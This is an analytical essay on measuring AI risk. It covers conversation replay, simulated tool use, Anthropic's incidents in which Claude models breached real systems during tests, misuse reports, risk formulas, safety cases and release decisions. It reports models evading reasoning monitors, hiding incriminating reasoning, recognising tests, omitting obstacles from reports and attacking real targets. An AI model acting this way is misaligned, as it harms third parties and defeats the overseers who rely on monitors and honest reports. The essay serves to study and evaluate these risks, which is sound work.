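Replaying conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for several kinds of ordinary evaluation.

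### Public conversations

Outside testers don't have access to OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, only a little better than chance.

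Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. For behaviours that the judge normally detects by reading the reasoning, the average error was 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An outside tester could use this method to tell whether a behaviour occurs roughly once in 1,000 responses or once in 100,000. It is too imprecise to check a developer's claim that a new model's failure rate is a third lower. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because the WildChat conversations all came from ChatGPT users.

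### Conversations with tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs or contact other services. The files and services will have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. They tested the imitation on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, asking GPT-5.4 to tell the real session from the simulated one. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it.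 A perfect imitation would score 50%.

That is a good result, but a newer model might spot the difference that GPT-5.4 missed. The team had also tuned the imitator against this kind of judge over eight rounds. The original conversation helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is when a new kind of failure seems most likely.

### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

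OpenAI used the method on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks through both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks), Sol received 73 (0.135%), and neither received any at level 4.

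If the tasks were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The 53% fall is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 69%. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for login details and keys.

The monitor may also have been worse at spotting Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's. It judged the models by their written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour only 47% as often as Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. People could help settle this by checking a sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning.

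The models' awareness of being tested could also have affected the result, since Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about its own use of Astra, because its employees' coding tasks differ from what customers do with the model.

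### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose that a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of 1.3 million contains at least one such failure is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}300{,}000}\approx 12\%$$

The forecast for GPT-5.4 used only about 200,000 earlier conversations, which lowers the chance of including a failure this rare to 2%. The invented assistant has 10 million conversations a day, so it would fail this way about once a day. A simulation would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including one such failure. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for those.

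A larger sample also helps only if someone notices the failure. An automated audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in roughly 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, but this assumes that the audit would recognise any kind that appeared at least ten times. They support that assumption with only one positive control, showing that the audit would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common misbehaviour, in GPT-5.1 before release.

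### Searching 481 million transcripts

To find out whether a particular kind of serious failure has happened, a developer can search all its records instead of sampling them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left them connected.

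Anthropic published a fuller review in September. The first three incidents came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

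It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

#### Why four in 481 million is not a useful rate

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one per 120 million, but we can learn little from it about customers' use of Claude because the transcripts were mainly records of tests and training. Many also came from settings where an incident like this was very unlikely or impossible, since Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and included tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Adding another 481 million training exercises with no internet access would have halved the rate without making any model safer.

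The three incidents in the first search give a rate of one in 47,000, about 2,500 times as high. The rate also depends on what is counted. The four incidents took place over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so it makes little sense to count a run as one transcript, equal to a short exchange.

A more useful rate would be the share of cybersecurity tests with accidental internet access in which the model attacked a real system. That share could be very high. When Anthropic simulated elements of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These aren't rates for real use either, because the scenario was designed to provoke the behaviour and the models may have realised it was a simulation.

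The count of four is also a minimum. The wider search found all four known incidents, but a method that finds four out of four could still have a sensitivity as low as 47% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The count also leaves out an incident that UK AISI reported in August from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it as a separate case in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

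Anthropic's tests of its monitors show how a search could miss even a serious case. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

#### What the transcripts can show

The transcripts are more useful for studying causes. Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5's behaviour barely changed as it got clearer evidence that the internet was real, and it stopped only when that evidence became unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it had identified as real, but did so much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Because only the clues changed, this is good evidence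 that they affected its behaviour.

Reruns can also show whether an outcome was typical. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. In most reruns it carried on, so the original transcript alone would have given too favourable an impression.

### Prevalence and cause

Developers sometimes publish estimates of how often a harm appears among their users. In the sample of real GPT-5.4 traffic, Williams and colleagues found that 5.2 in 100,000 responses mirrored, reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Another 3.7 in 100,000 gave unsafe help involving self-harm. The invented assistant would send about 2,600 responses of the first kind a day if it had the same rate and gave five responses per conversation.

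Finding 2,600 flagged responses would be a good reason to improve the model, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had made anyone ill. The figure counts responses, not people, and a few people in very long conversations could account for many of them. The judge's only input is the conversation, so its flags don't show what happened to the user afterwards. The flag rate is also so low that a false-positive rate of 0.005% would produce nearly all the flags.

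Even with perfect data on users' health, the direction of causation would be unclear. A response can only mirror a delusion the user has already expressed. People who are becoming unwell may also talk to a chatbot more, so heavy use would be correlated with illness even if the chatbot had no effect.

Suppose 1,000 users receive such a response and 50 of them go into hospital within a month. If 50 out of 1,000 similar people would have gone into hospital without the chatbot, it added no admissions. If 30 would have, it added 20, and if 60 would have, it prevented 10. The share of harmful responses is the same in all three scenarios. The total effect also depends on people the chatbot persuaded to get help, and a count of harmful responses doesn't include them.

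A developer could learn more by giving a new safeguard to a random half of users first and comparing the two groups. This would estimate the safeguard's effect on outcomes the developer can observe, but not the effect of having the chatbot, because both groups would have it.

### Incident and misuse reports

A well-documented incident shows that a behavior can occur under real conditions, not just in tests. It can also disprove the claim that a safeguard or set of tests was sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but has since added one.

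Some incidents also show that the system caused a particular harm. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. They would not have done so without that run. Causation is much clearer here than in most cases of misuse, where the person might have used another tool. But one proven harm is not enough to estimate how much harm to expect next year.

An incident report is less certain about why something happened than about what happened. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its account of which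 systems the models had entered changed much less.

Incident databases make such events easier to find, but an entry isn't independent confirmation of the developer's account. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary. The summary lists three affected organisations and dates from April to July, so it doesn't cover the incident from January. Treating Anthropic's report, the database entry and several news stories as separate evidence would count the same disclosure many times. The number of entries could also rise because companies have become more open about incidents.

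Misuse reports describe people a developer has caught misusing its AI systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Reports like this can establish that people have attempted a particular kind of misuse, and sometimes how far they got, which helps testers choose realistic scenarios.

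Developers' reports of misuse can't establish how common misuse is, because the developer chooses which cases to publish and doesn't know about the ones it missed. If a developer catches 20 operations one year and 40 the next, misuse may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while the share caught rose from 20% to 40%. The reports also rarely show what the AI system added, since the operation might have gone ahead without it.

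An absence of misuse reports is informative only if someone was looking for misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, and the system kept no record of flags for later review. If a perfect detector had checked a random sample of 133 million exchanges and found nothing, the rule of three would limit the rate of misuse to about 1 in 44 million. Because no detector was running, the absence of flags doesn't limit the rate. Anthropic could still search the raw transcripts, but what it found would depend on the sensitivity of that search.

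## Combining the evidence into an estimate of added risk

To estimate how many successful attacks a system adds, a developer needs to know how many people would attempt one, how many of them would get help from the system, how often they would succeed without it, and how much the help would improve their chances. No single study supplies all of this. Red-teamers learn whether people can get past the safeguards, but not how many attackers will try. Uplift trials usually give participants the model with its safeguards off, so they can't show how many attackers would get past those safeguards.

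### An invented case

Suppose that $N$ people a year would attempt some kind of attack whether or not the invented assistant existed, and that each would have a chance $b$ of succeeding without it. A share $s$ of them get past its safeguards, and its help multiplies their chance of success by the uplift ratio $u$. The rest have the same chance as before. The expected number of successful attacks is $Nb$ without the assistant and $N[s\,u\,b+(1-s)\,b]$ with it, so the assistant adds

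$$N\times s\times(u-1)\times b$$

With 100 attackers a year, a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, a 0.1% chance of success without the assistant and an uplift ratio of 3, the assistant adds 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years. This is in addition to the one every 10 years that would happen without it.

If the ratio could be anything from 0.8 to 8, the estimate ranges from −0.004 to 0.14 added successes a year. A ratio below 1 means that the assistant misleads attackers more than it helps them. The other terms can matter as much. With a ratio of 3 and a baseline chance of 1% instead of 0.1%, the assistant would add 0.4 successes a year.

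| Term | Evidence that informs it | What rests on intelligence or expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| $N$, attackers a year | Past attacks and developers' misuse reports | Almost all of it |
| $s$, chance of getting past safeguards | Red-team findings, attack success rates and classifier accuracy reports | How skilled and persistent real attackers are |
| $b$, chance of success without the system | Past attempts and the control groups of uplift trials | The steps that trials leave out |
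| $u$, uplift ratio | Uplift trials, with benchmarks as a guide to newer models | Whether the effect on harmless tasks carries over to an attack |

For biological weapons, $N$ is probably not zero. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for this purpose. Intelligence agencies may know about attempts that developers miss, but they rarely publish what they know.

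The four terms also have to describe the same people. If a developer took $s$ from prize competitors, $b$ and $u$ from undergraduates in a laboratory trial, and $N$ from a study of terrorist groups, the product would not describe any real group of attackers.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts attacks, not victims. If each success killed 1,000 people, 0.04 a year would mean 40 expected deaths a year, and if each killed a million, it would mean 40,000. AI could also make attacks worse without making them more likely to succeed. If a successful attack does harm $D_0$ on average without the assistant's help and $D_1$ with it, the added harm is

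$$N\,s\,b\,(u\,D_1-D_0)$$

This can be large even when $u$ is 1.

Some people might attempt an attack only because the assistant makes it seem feasible. Suppose there are 50 of them a year, that 40 can't get past the safeguards and give up, and that the other ten each have a 0.3% chance of success. They would add 0.03 successes a year, nearly doubling the total.

Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the terms depend on each other. Suppose that half of the 100 attackers are skilled, with a 35% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 0.19% chance of succeeding without AI. For the other half, the chances are 5% and 0.01%. The averages are still 20% and 0.1%, but the assistant now adds 0.067 successes a year instead of 0.04, because the people who get past the safeguards are mostly the skilled ones, who are better able to use its help. If AI multiplies the skilled attackers'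 chance of success by only 1.5, and the others' by 4.5, the added successes fall to about 0.018 a year.

If nobody can succeed without AI, the ratio of the two chances of success is infinite, so the calculation has to use their difference instead. If AI raises the chance from zero to 0.2%, the assistant adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.04 again.

### Marginal risk

So far, we have assumed that attackers who don't use the assistant use no AI at all. Suppose instead that every attacker could use a rival system that doubles their chance of success. Without the assistant, there would be 0.2 successes a year. With it, 20 attackers switch to the assistant and 80 stay with the rival, which gives 0.22. The assistant now adds 0.02 successes a year, half the earlier figure, and it would add none if the rival were equally helpful.

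Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed an influential framework for comparisons of this kind in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They used "marginal risk" to mean the risk that models whose weights anyone can download add to that of existing technology, such as web search. Under their framework, analysts should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and present evidence of what the models add. They should also consider how easily society could defend against the new risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

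In its Risk Reports, Anthropic defines marginal risk differently, as the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. Absolute risk matters because two systems that help attackers equally can each have a marginal risk of zero, even though attackers would succeed less often if neither existed.

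### Quantitative risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turns this kind of calculation into a procedure. Analysts choose a scenario and break its risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change given a measurable indicator, such as a model's benchmark score. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and expresses the result as expected economic damage per year.

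*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies it to a novice with a basic scientific education who tries to use a known biological agent against civilians. The scenario is meant to represent the harm described in thresholds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so that one risk model can help compare all three. The scenario has six stages in sequence.

Splitting an attack into stages shows how small gains can multiply. If AI made each of six stages 20% more likely to succeed, the chance of completing all six would rise by a factor of $1.2^6$, or about 3. A trial that covered only three of the stages would measure an increase by a factor of about 1.7. But AI could make five stages certain to succeed and still leave the attack very unlikely if the sixth almost always failed.

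The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. Suppose that in the invented case an expert is 95% confident that each of $N$, $s$, $b$ and $u-1$ is within a factor of 3 of its central value. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 95% of the simulated results fall between about 0.004 and 0.36 added successes a year. Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest would give a wider range, from 0.0005 to 3.2, but the expert is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about every factor. The simulated results average about 0.075, nearly twice the central estimate, because the few very high results pull the average up.

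The simulation can be no more accurate than the experts' ranges. An expert who overestimates attackers' skill will probably set both $s$ and $b$ too high, so the true uncertainty is wider than the simulation shows.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a main claim, narrower claims that support it, and evidence for each narrower claim. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators use it to justify running a particular installation.

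A safety case needs only limits on the terms of the calculation, not precise values. Suppose the hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant adds fewer than 0.01 successful attacks a year. It could argue that the assistant gives attackers no useful help, so $u$ is close to 1 and the safeguards hardly matter. Or it could accept that $u$ might be as high as 8 and argue that the safeguards are strong. With 100 attackers and a baseline chance of 0.1%, $s$ would then have to be below about 1.4%. A critic can see which claim the argument depends on and challenge it, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the system is safe.

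In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that checking such arguments is the most urgent task, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing more evidence. That seems right where the evidence is thin, since a well-organised argument can't make up for missing measurements, though laying out the argument helps show which ones are needed.

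### Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It argued that its weaker models would give attackers little help even without safeguards, and that its stronger models might give substantial help but had safeguards that attackers would struggle to get past. The first argument limits $u$ in the formula, and the second limits $s$.

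#### The evidence on uplift

The evidence on $u$ included a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. People with only the internet scored 25% on a detailed rubric, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53, just below the 2.8 at which its stricter safeguards would apply. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70.

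A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which is well within the margin of error for Opus 4. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic didn't treat the result as reassuring and applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

The 2.53 is also a ratio of marks for a written plan, so it can't simply replace $u$. All participants made critical errors, so counting only workable plans would have left no successes to compare. Because the control group scored 25%, the ratio could not exceed 4, however much a model helped. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, because it already applied the stricter safeguards to every model at or above Opus 4's level. The case for the strongest models therefore depended mainly on $s$.

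#### The evidence on safeguards

Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that are publicly known and leave the model's abilities largely intact. It had earlier predicted that such a jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As of February, it knew of none that had become public since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025, though it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones testers reported privately.

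The prediction about days is not an estimate of $s$. Suppose a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, at random, and an attacker's project lasts 60 days. The attacker would have access on about six days. That may be too little for an attacker who needs steady guidance, but one who needs only a single long session would have a 99.8% chance of getting it. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't confident about how much contact an attacker needs, and that it is less confident in the safeguards if short sessions are enough.

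Anthropic also listed its uncertainties about attackers' skill, the importance of tacit knowledge, and how well test tasks represent the real ones. These uncertainties affect $b$ and $u$. Anthropic gave no figure for $b$ or $N$, so "very low" was a judgement based on the evidence rather than a calculation.

#### The August revision

In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" because of the eleven-month gap in classifier coverage on its human feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed there. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse.

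The rating rose even though the search found no clear misuse. This makes sense, because the February argument covered only the routes Anthropic had thought of. It listed eight ways an attacker might get help but did not consider the feedback platforms, so Anthropic concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

The rating for novel weapons is harder to follow. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to develop them, and rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers. Yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, lists only two of the four ratings as having risen, and novel weapons is not one of them. Both assessments could be right if "low"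 covers a wide range of risk, but then a reader can't tell how far the risk rose within that range. Mowshowitz similarly complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

### METR's reviews

METR's reviews of other sections of these reports suggest that a rating can be right even when the argument for it is weak. METR (2026) examined the February section on automated research, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe as very low. METR agreed with the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It thought that a staff survey provided little information about overall risk, partly because the sample was small, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

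*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses an August section that is closer to a formal safety case. Anthropic divides the risk by kind of misalignment, then breaks each part into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

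The October reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but they can't easily find out what the company has left out. For example, a reader could not have discovered the gap in the classifiers from the February report.

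METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data, for its November review of the August section on automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### Numbers or words

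The main objection to numerical estimates is that they make guesses look like measurements. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that rare, high-impact events lack reliable estimates, and that critics have heavily contested past attempts for depending on so many assumptions. Experts can be wrong even about much simpler questions, such as how many novices would complete the Active Site trial's core tasks without AI, so their estimates of $b$ for a real attack could be much further off.

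We are unlikely to be able to correct such errors soon by counting attacks. In the invented case, there are 0.1 successful attacks a year without the assistant and 0.14 with it. The chance of five years without a successful attack is about 61% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher rate, so five years without one would give us almost no evidence about which rate was right.

A verbal rating such as "very low" also depends on assumptions about $N$ and $b$, but readers can't see them. Two people may appear to agree on the rating when one means a 1% chance a year and the other means 1 in 100,000. If they gave numbers, they could see that they differ by a factor of 1,000 and work out which term is responsible. I think a wide range with its assumptions stated is more useful than a single number or a verbal rating, provided that nobody reports 0.04 as if it were an observed rate.

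Numerical estimates are most useful for comparing options. If better safeguards cut $s$ from 20% to 5%, they remove three quarters of the added attacks in the basic formula, whether there are ten attackers a year or 10,000. A developer can therefore learn a lot about which of two safeguards to choose without knowing $N$ or $b$. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is harder, because the same safeguard tests and uplift trial could be consistent with either 0.01 or 1 added attack a year.

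## How developers use the evidence in release decisions

When developers decide whether to release a model, they don't know how many more attacks it would lead to. The largest companies base the decision on capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require stricter safeguards. They then have to judge which thresholds the model has reached and whether its safeguards are good enough for that level.

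### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, including real-time classifiers and tighter security for the model's weights. The uplift of 2.53 in its in-house trial was just below the 2.8 threshold for those safeguards. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, as it had been able to do for earlier models.

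When critics ask for failure rates, the developers' best reply is that a decision like this one doesn't need them. Let $q$ be the probability that the model is dangerous without extra safeguards, $L$ the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them, $e$ the share of that loss they would prevent, and $K$ their cost, including the harmless requests they would block. The safeguards are worth adding when

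$$q\,e\,L>K$$

Suppose $L$ is 100 times $K$ and the safeguards would prevent half of the loss. The developer should then add them unless it is at least 98% sure that the model isn't dangerous. If it still sees a 30% chance of danger after testing, the safeguards are worth adding even if it has overestimated the loss tenfold. So a very rough guess about attackers can be enough to estimate $L$ for this decision.

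Google DeepMind made a similar decision about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. The company's safety framework defines critical capability levels, with early-warning thresholds below them. According to the model card, Deep Think's knowledge of some aspects of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reached the early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the critical level.

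Because tests can understate a model's ability, developers can sensibly set a warning level below the critical level, provided the gap between them is wide enough. If a score of 80% would mean that a model had reached the critical level, and better tools could raise its score by 30 points, the warning would have to come at 50%.

OpenAI applied the same rule to hacking. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", citing its latest internal tests and expert assessments. By the release on 3 September 2026, OpenAI was saying that the model did have these capabilities. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the company's Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways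 to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

*Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the launch of Claude Mythos 5, reports that Anthropic found it difficult to say whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse the model. Anthropic did not need to settle that question before deciding to give Mythos 5 only to selected partners at first and to release a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public.

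The precautionary rule helps much less in deciding whether a model with safeguards is safe enough to release. In the example above, with a 30% chance of danger, the developer should add the safeguards whether they prevent 90% of the loss or only 30%. But the remaining expected loss is $3K$ in the first case and $21K$ in the second. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs evidence about how well the safeguards work against real attackers, which is much harder to get.

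A developer also can't apply the rule to every threshold. No test can completely rule out a capability, so a developer that assumed a dangerous capability was present whenever there was doubt would treat every model as having reached the highest level. At some point it has to say that a model is probably below the next threshold, and for that it needs evidence that the model lacks the capability.

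### The GPT-6.2 decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess each threshold from those it treats as merely informative, so readers can see which results could have changed a decision. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the decisions. Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. Unlike Sol, Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released that does.

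Decisions that a model has reached a capability threshold are the easiest to defend. If a model found and exploited unknown flaws during a test, it can do so under those conditions, and the only serious doubts are whether the test was realistic and the scoring was right. If OpenAI set the threshold too low or misread a result, the consequence is some unnecessary protection.

Keeping both models below Critical for biology requires stronger evidence. Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly overall on the tests for the Critical level. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label but is not confident that they don't. SecureBio's independent tests also showed mixed changes and no distinct jump. These results are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is about as capable in biology as GPT-6 Astra. They support rating GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical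 only if GPT-6 Astra was safely below it, so the decision depends partly on GPT-6 Astra's earlier rating.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for alignment. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and this could make an unchanged score misleading. Suppose that both models misbehave in 10% of test runs overall and in 2% of the runs they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 20% of runs and the newer one 40%, their misbehaviour rates in the remaining runs are 12% and about 15%. (If recognising a test made them behave worse, the error would go the other way.)

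In some tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A report of no problems from such a monitor is therefore weaker evidence of safety for this model than for the last one. Mowshowitz thinks monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

The card describes the safeguards as OpenAI's "strongest safeguards yet". This compares them with earlier safeguards but doesn't establish that they are strong enough for a model with dangerous abilities in three areas. OpenAI also discloses that resistance to jailbreaks fell during development and that, in response, it adjusted what the models refuse. This is a good use of attack success rates, because a rise between versions is a reason to look for the cause even if real attackers succeed at a different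 rate.

### Three weeks of outside testing

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. The most important finding was that the early variant refused 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA-synthesis screening. Earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused all of these requests with the classifiers off. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

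| Configuration | Requests refused | Who could encounter it |
|---|---:|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% | Testers only |
| Early variant, classifiers off | 2.1% | Testers only, because OpenAI replaced it |
| Updated variant, classifiers off | 100% | Customers with trusted access, or attackers who bypass the classifiers |
| Three variants with full production safeguards | 100% | Ordinary users |

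The last column is an interpretation, since OpenAI's arrangements for trusted customers may differ from the tested configuration. If SecureBio had tested only the production system, it would have seen every request refused, because the classifiers blocked requests that the model would have answered.

The weakness mattered because classifiers can fail. Suppose attackers get past them with 5% of requests, and that doing so doesn't change how the model responds. The early variant would then respond to about 4.9% of all requests without refusing, and the updated variant to none.

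The evidence for the fix is weaker than the evidence for the failure. SecureBio had told OpenAI what was wrong, so the 100% refusal rate shows only that OpenAI corrected the behaviour on this test. A new set of requests would show how far the correction extends. The model also still had the underlying ability. Its variant without safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test, close to the 72.8% of the equivalent GPT-6 Astra variant.

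Outside testing changed the model before the public could use it, and this didn't require estimating how many customers would ask for such help. Benchmarks and red-teaming fit into the 22 days between first access and release, but a trial like Active Site's doesn't, so evidence about uplift usually has to come from trials of older models.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the second biology threshold

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for defensive or medical work have to apply. Claims about what the model can do therefore apply to both, but anyone describing what it will do for a user has to specify which one.

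Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two biology thresholds. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on an exercise that informed this decision. Participants had up to 16 hours to complete a research task with the model, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports.

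| Result | Finding |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score of any report to date | 3 out of 10 |
| Graders' estimate of the time to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Bacteriophage participants who said they couldn't have finished in time without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |

The last three results suggest a large uplift, but none of them measures it. No group worked without the model, so 27 of 32 participants were guessing what they would have managed alone. They may be right about the deadline, since few people could do 15 days of work in two. But the graders were estimating the time needed to reproduce reports they considered barely feasible. If a plan is unworkable, using a model to produce it in two days instead of 15 saves time but doesn't make the plan more workable.

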